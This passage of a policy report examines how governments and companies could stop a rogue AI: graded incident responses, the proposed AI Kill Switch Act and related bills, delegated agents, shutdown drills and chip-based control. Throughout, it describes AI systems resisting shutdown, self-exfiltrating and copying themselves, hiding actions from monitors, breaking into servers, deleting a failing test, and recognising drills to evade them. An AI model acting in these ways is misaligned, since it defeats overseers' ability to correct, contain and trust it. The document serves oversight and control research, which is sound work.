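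Once they knew they faced a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also asked for ways to shut down particular machines, because they doubted the government could shut down everything or would know where to start. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so the government would need a secure alternative. Some participants suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the response.

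Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. This is weak evidence about a real AI, because RAND had written the spread into the scenario. The exercise is more informative about the officials, who lacked a plan, a list of systems to disconnect and a quick way to identify the attacker. A real government might lose days for the same reasons.

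### Graded responses

A government with only extreme options might hesitate until it was too late. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a graded series of responses instead. He separates hostile incidents, in which an AI deliberately resists control, from accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow.

| Class | Response to a hostile AI | Response to an accident |
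|---|---|---|
| 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, mandatory human checks |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Cutting off networks and computing power, coordinated action between countries | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing |
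| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. A hostile AI could adapt to automatic measures, so he recommends that people authorise each measure against it and keep the measure in place until they have verified that relaxing it is safe.

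His rule for moving to a higher class is that the incident should be about as harmful as the response would be. This would reserve Class 2 for the most extreme emergencies, because cutting off power could endanger billions of people who depend on it for food, water and medical care.

Containing an AI doesn't remove it. A hostile AI might leave dormant copies on ordinary devices, and the copies could start again when the restrictions ended. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to neutralise the threat before they restore normal service. He thinks Vermeer's hunter-killer would be more useful at this stage than during containment, because it can't quickly cut off the infrastructure the AI needs.

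The scheme has gaps, several of which he acknowledges. The boundaries between the classes are unclear, and he says little about how countries would coordinate. For Class 1, he also assumes that the AI depends on infrastructure that governments can control, but a group of small models on home computers might not need it.

### Acting before the copies spread

One hostile situation Gruetzemacher describes is the "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a capable AI has escaped control but before it has spread or secured backups. The AI still depends on computers and networks that people can identify, so closing one facility might be enough to stop it. This supports the view that early action matters more than any worldwide measure.

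An AI could make many copies of itself while people decide how to respond. If its copies double every three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate of days, one copy becomes five after a week, which is how long the officials in RAND's exercise went without knowing who had attacked them. There would be about 13 copies after 11 days, the time OpenAI took to decide to stop its test after agents began using the new message board, and about 1,000 after 30 days. At the rate in Palisade's simulation, there would be about 50 after five hours, and people might have no time to meet and decide.

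Early mistakes also do less harm. If officials wrongly isolate one data centre, its customers lose service for a while, whereas people die if officials wrongly cut off a country's electricity. Officials can therefore take small, early steps on weaker evidence. Laws that require a shutdown capability would also help most at this stage, while the developer still runs every copy.

But early action depends on somebody noticing the escape, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. OpenAI was slow to act even against agents that made little effort to hide, so an AI that concealed its first copies might go unnoticed until the window for early action had closed. Even if the first outbreak of an open-weight model is ended, anyone who has downloaded the weights can start another copy.

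Vermeer deliberately left local measures out of his study, so he did not directly compare early action with worldwide responses. But his doubts about all three worldwide options are a strong reason to put more effort into detection and local shutdowns. Governments would still need ways to act later, and an AI's dependence on data-centre hardware may provide one. If an AI needs large servers to remain dangerous, closing the facilities that run it could weaken it severely, even after smaller copies have reached thousands of homes. This will be less effective if models that fit on one graphics card become as capable as those that now need a server.

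## Stop mechanisms for AI systems

A developer can stop every copy of an AI by stopping inference, as long as the developer still runs all of them. A law could require developers to keep that ability and specify who may order them to use it. This would deliberately give AI systems a hub that people can switch off.

The main US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

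### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If one chip rented for $2 an hour, that sum would pay for about 5,700 chips running for a year.

The company behind the system must also meet three conditions. It operates the system or a product that contains it, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

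The revenue condition could leave out some of the newest models. A model released in January has no revenue from the year before, and it is unclear from the text whether it counts as the same technology as the version it replaces. A model that a company uses only internally may never qualify. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

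### What "throttle, suspend, or shut down" requires

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lieu writes that developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The bill's own list of compulsory abilities is slightly different. A company would have to be able to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky;
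- shut the system down.

DHS only has to consider requiring the measures in a separate list, which includes throttling (slowing a system without stopping it), cutting a system's computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes some of these as duties, but DHS could decide not to require them.

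Throttling the ten translating agents' inference to a quarter of its usual speed would stretch their five-day job to 20 days. Throttling gives people time to investigate, but a harmful task that needs only a few more steps might still finish. Suspending the agents' shared account would stop all ten without affecting other customers, while stopping inference altogether would halt every customer's work.

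The bill doesn't define "shut down" or set a time limit for it. After an emergency order, a company must act as soon as practicable and preserve the weights and operating records. Investigators could use these to study what went wrong, but the company could restart the system later, and a thief could still steal the weights.

### Reports, orders and penalties

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The term includes sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding actions or abilities from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

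That last definition is very broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. It might cover a coding agent that deleted a failing test to make its program appear to work.

Once DHS determined that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

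Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher fine would be almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year from its AI, but only about 15 per cent of the daily revenue of one that earned $50 billion a year. The larger company might choose to pay the fine while it fought the order. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

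The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, while the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and that it involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. DHS could argue that agents attacking another company's servers had left the test. It would have more trouble showing that the developer had earned $500 million from the model, since the developer had never sold it.

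On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Other bills and the European stop button

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but would let the developer decide when to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that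 analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The act contains no shutdown order. The Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could matter for unreleased models.

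The European Union took a different approach in its AI Act of 2024, whose rules for high-risk systems are being phased in. Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in hiring or critical infrastructure, rather than its training cost. The requirement for a safe state partly answers Paul's question, since medical software that stopped halfway through a calculation could do harm.

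| | Model served by its developer | Agent run by a customer | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer can stop inference | Stops if it uses that developer's service | Out of reach, unless a covered company hosts them |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer can use its switch | Stops if it uses that developer's service | The developer has no practical way to stop someone else's copy |
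| Stop Rogue AI Act | No power to stop it | Guidelines could help the customer find and control it | Guidelines could help an organisation find agents that use them |
| Article 14 | Covered only when part of a high-risk system | The person overseeing a high-risk system can stop it | The same person can stop a high-risk system built on them |

The American shutdown bills give the stop switch to the developer, which can stop many customers' agents at once. Under Article 14, the people using a particular system have the switch, so it can work even when the model runs on their own computers. Article 14 does little against criminals, who have no reason to install a switch or use it.

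### Stopping an agent that has delegated its work

Suppose a furniture retailer uses an AI agent to prepare for a sale. The agent runs on a model served by Developer A. At 9 am the agent delegates three tasks to agents at other companies. At noon the retailer notices a serious mistake in the plan and stops its own agent.

| Company | Delegated task | What its agent runs on | Who can stop the agent | What could remain afterwards |
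|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company | Book lorries | Developer A's service | The freight company or Developer A | Lorries already booked |
| Timber supplier | Order $2,000 of timber every 15 minutes on the retailer's account | Developer B's service | The supplier or Developer B | Timber already ordered |
| Pricing firm | Write a script that cuts the retailer's prices every hour | Downloaded weights on its own server | The pricing firm | The script, which needs no AI to run |

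All three agents continue after noon because they already have their instructions. Suspending the retailer's account with Developer A doesn't stop any of them, since the freight company has its own account. If Developer A stops inference for everyone, the freight agent stops, but so does the work of many uninvolved customers, and the timber orders and price cuts continue.

A critic quoted by Computer Weekly raised the same problem, arguing that a switch "has to reach what the agent can do and touch, not just its thinking", because a rogue agent might already have established itself on its target's network.

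To stop everything, the retailer first needs to know which agents received the work. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that very general abilities may first appear in groups of cooperating agents rather than in a single model. They propose that such agents trade with each other in controlled markets where people can audit the transactions. The audit trail would let the retailer trace its three tasks and any further tasks the other agents had passed on.

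The number of agents can grow quickly. If every agent delegates to three others for three rounds, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, and stopping the first removes only one of them. The records also have to be complete. If one of the three agents in the first round keeps no records, investigators may be able to find that agent but not the 12 below it.

Permissions that expire can stop work even when the records are incomplete. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials for agents. Suppose the other companies' agents can use the retailer's accounts for only 30 minutes at a time, and the retailer's own agent has to renew this permission. Once that agent stops, the timber supplier can place at most two more orders. The price script also loses access to the retailer's website, even if nobody has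 found the script.

This protection covers only systems that check the permission, so the agents could still do harm elsewhere. The renewal service also becomes a hub, and if it fails for more than half an hour, legitimate work stops too. A longer limit would make such interruptions rarer but would let unwanted work continue longer.

### Deciding when to stop

Someone still has to decide to use a stop mechanism. In September 2026, an OpenAI run was flagged about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. In that time, the timber supplier's agent would have placed ten orders worth $20,000. Part of the delay may have passed before anyone saw the warning, but a company should be able to turn off a run it controls much faster. By November, OpenAI had a central system for stopping its runs.

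Companies could reduce the delay by pausing a run automatically after a warning, while people decide whether it should continue. But if most warnings are false, most pauses will interrupt legitimate runs. Suppose a company gets 100 warnings a month, only one of them is real, and each takes two and a half hours to review. Automatic pauses would stop the one dangerous run two and a half hours earlier, but would also interrupt legitimate runs for almost 250 hours in total. That would be worthwhile if the dangerous run could break into a hospital's computers, but not if it could only waste money.

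A government order would probably take longer. DHS would have to learn of the incident, determine that it met the legal definition, consult two other officials and send the order. The company would then have to carry it out. The bill sets deadlines for appeals but none for issuing an order. In a fast-moving incident, the company's own staff would therefore usually have to act first. The government's power seems most useful when a company refuses to act or wants to restart too soon.

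It can also be unclear which company is responsible for stopping an AI system. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down the AI in a business product. TechTarget advises customers to consider writing intervention powers into their vendor contracts, which could settle this before an emergency.

### Drills for whole teams

A company that has never tested its stop mechanism may find out during an emergency that it doesn't work. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. The company sells security software and so has an interest in the problem, but even a much lower figure would be a reason for concern.

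One proposal is to hold stand-down drills that test agents as a team, because testing them one at a time can give false confidence. If each agent independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying a stop order, the chance that all the agents in a team of ten will stop is only about 90 per cent.

Agents can also undo each other's stops without intending to resist. PANDA, the software that recovers from crashes, hands a silent agent's work to another agent. Unless its designers had programmed it to distinguish deliberate stops from crashes, it might also hand over the work of an agent that was stopped on purpose. An operator who stopped the agents one after another could then watch the team replace them. Testing an agent on its own would never reveal this, because no teammate would be there to take over its work.

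A useful drill for the furniture retailer would include the other three companies. All four would start harmless practice tasks, the retailer would issue a stop command at an unannounced time, and the companies would record when each agent, script and order ended. They could then repeat the drill with one company out of contact. If an AI recognised the test and was disposed to avoid shutdown, the drill would not show how it would behave in a real emergency.

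### Arguments against a central stop

A stop mechanism can be a single point of failure. A critic in Computer Weekly warned that criminals might steal a company's shutdown button, fake a shutdown order or demand a ransom. The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this risk by leaving each company in control of its own systems. As Anadolu Agency explains, DHS would have no direct access to the companies' servers and no universal switch. An attacker who took control of one company's mechanism could still interrupt service for all its customers.

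Sharing control of a stop mechanism among several people can make it both more secure and more reliable. Suppose one person holds the key, with a 1 per cent chance that someone steals it and a 10 per cent chance that the holder can't be reached in an emergency. If three people each hold a key instead, and the mechanism requires any two, the chance that a thief gets enough keys falls to about 0.03 per cent and the chance that too few holders can respond falls to 2.8 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. But waiting for a second person takes time, and the benefit could disappear if all three use the same faulty login system (a common-cause failure).

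A government might also misuse the power. "The catch", according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, is that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. An administration could threaten a company it disliked, and the broad definition of loss of control would make a pretext easier to find. The bill requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it allows a court challenge. But an order would stay in force while DHS reconsidered it, so a company could lose a week's business before DHS even answered.

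Kennedy's bill avoids this danger by leaving the decision to developers, but developers lose money when they stop a popular product. It might be better to let developers stop a system immediately and let the government order a short stop that only a court could extend. Neither approach would prevent misuse by a company that controlled a model many others relied on.

The practical objection is that a shutdown would interrupt services people need. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt business workflows overnight. The bill directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. A company could often begin by suspending one account. Barlet and Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, advise customers to list the processes that depend on AI, prepare fallbacks and avoid relying on one provider.

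However, fallbacks can undermine a stop. If the retailer's software automatically switched to Developer B whenever Developer A was unavailable, stopping inference at Developer A would hardly interrupt the faulty plan. An earlier version of the same model, used as a fallback, might also repeat the mistake. Customers therefore need a fallback that keeps the essential service going without resuming the stopped task. For example, a hospital could go back to checking prescriptions by hand.

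IT Brew asks whether agents that can escape their limits might also turn off a kill switch. That is a good reason to keep the switch out of their reach. An agent might disable a stop program on the computer where it works, but a developer can also refuse its next request for inference, which the agent would find harder to prevent. This is no longer true if the agent controls the developer's systems or can run its weights elsewhere.

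Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, a company that helps customers monitor their agents, compares a universal AI off switch to shutting down the internet globally and calls it "near impossible to implement today". This is a strong argument against promising that any law could stop all AI, but a much weaker one against a law for the largest hosted models, because their developers already control whether each request gets an answer. Rebholz recommends that organisations control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's, which they could do with or without a new law from Congress.

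### Control through chips and data centres

Governments could also place the hub in the hardware that every model needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, makes the best-known case for this. It argues that large amounts of computing power are easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are detectable, their owners can exclude users, people can count the chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

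One possible mechanism is a chip that needs a digital licence, which a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop working. Another is to require several parties to agree before a large, risky training run could begin. Unlike a kill switch, this control would prevent a run from starting rather than stop one already under way.

Hardware control can stop systems that a developer's switch can't. If someone downloads a large model and runs it in a rented data centre, the developer has no control over that copy, but the data centre's owner can cut the power. Doing so would cause far less damage than the worldwide measures that Vermeer examined for RAND, though it wouldn't stop small models running on home computers.

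Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that these powers could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and that attackers might exploit a switch built into chips. They recommended focusing on very large computing facilities and leaving ordinary computers alone. A shared licensing system would also create a new common-cause risk, because a faulty renewal could stop chips in many otherwise separate data centres.

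By late 2026, the main shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, had adopted only part of this approach. It uses the cost of computing power to decide which models to cover, and it would require DHS to consider whether developers should be able to throttle that power. But it puts no duties on chip makers, or on data-centre owners who only rent out machines. On 28 September, Nvidia launched Sentry, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection meant to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries. IT Brew presents it as a defence for organisations, which differs from a licence that lets a regulator turn off someone else's chips.

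Licensing would also take years to reach most machines, because chips already in use might not support it. If owners replaced a quarter of today's chips each year, a quarter would still be running without a licence after three years. Owners who wanted to avoid the rule could keep their old chips longer.
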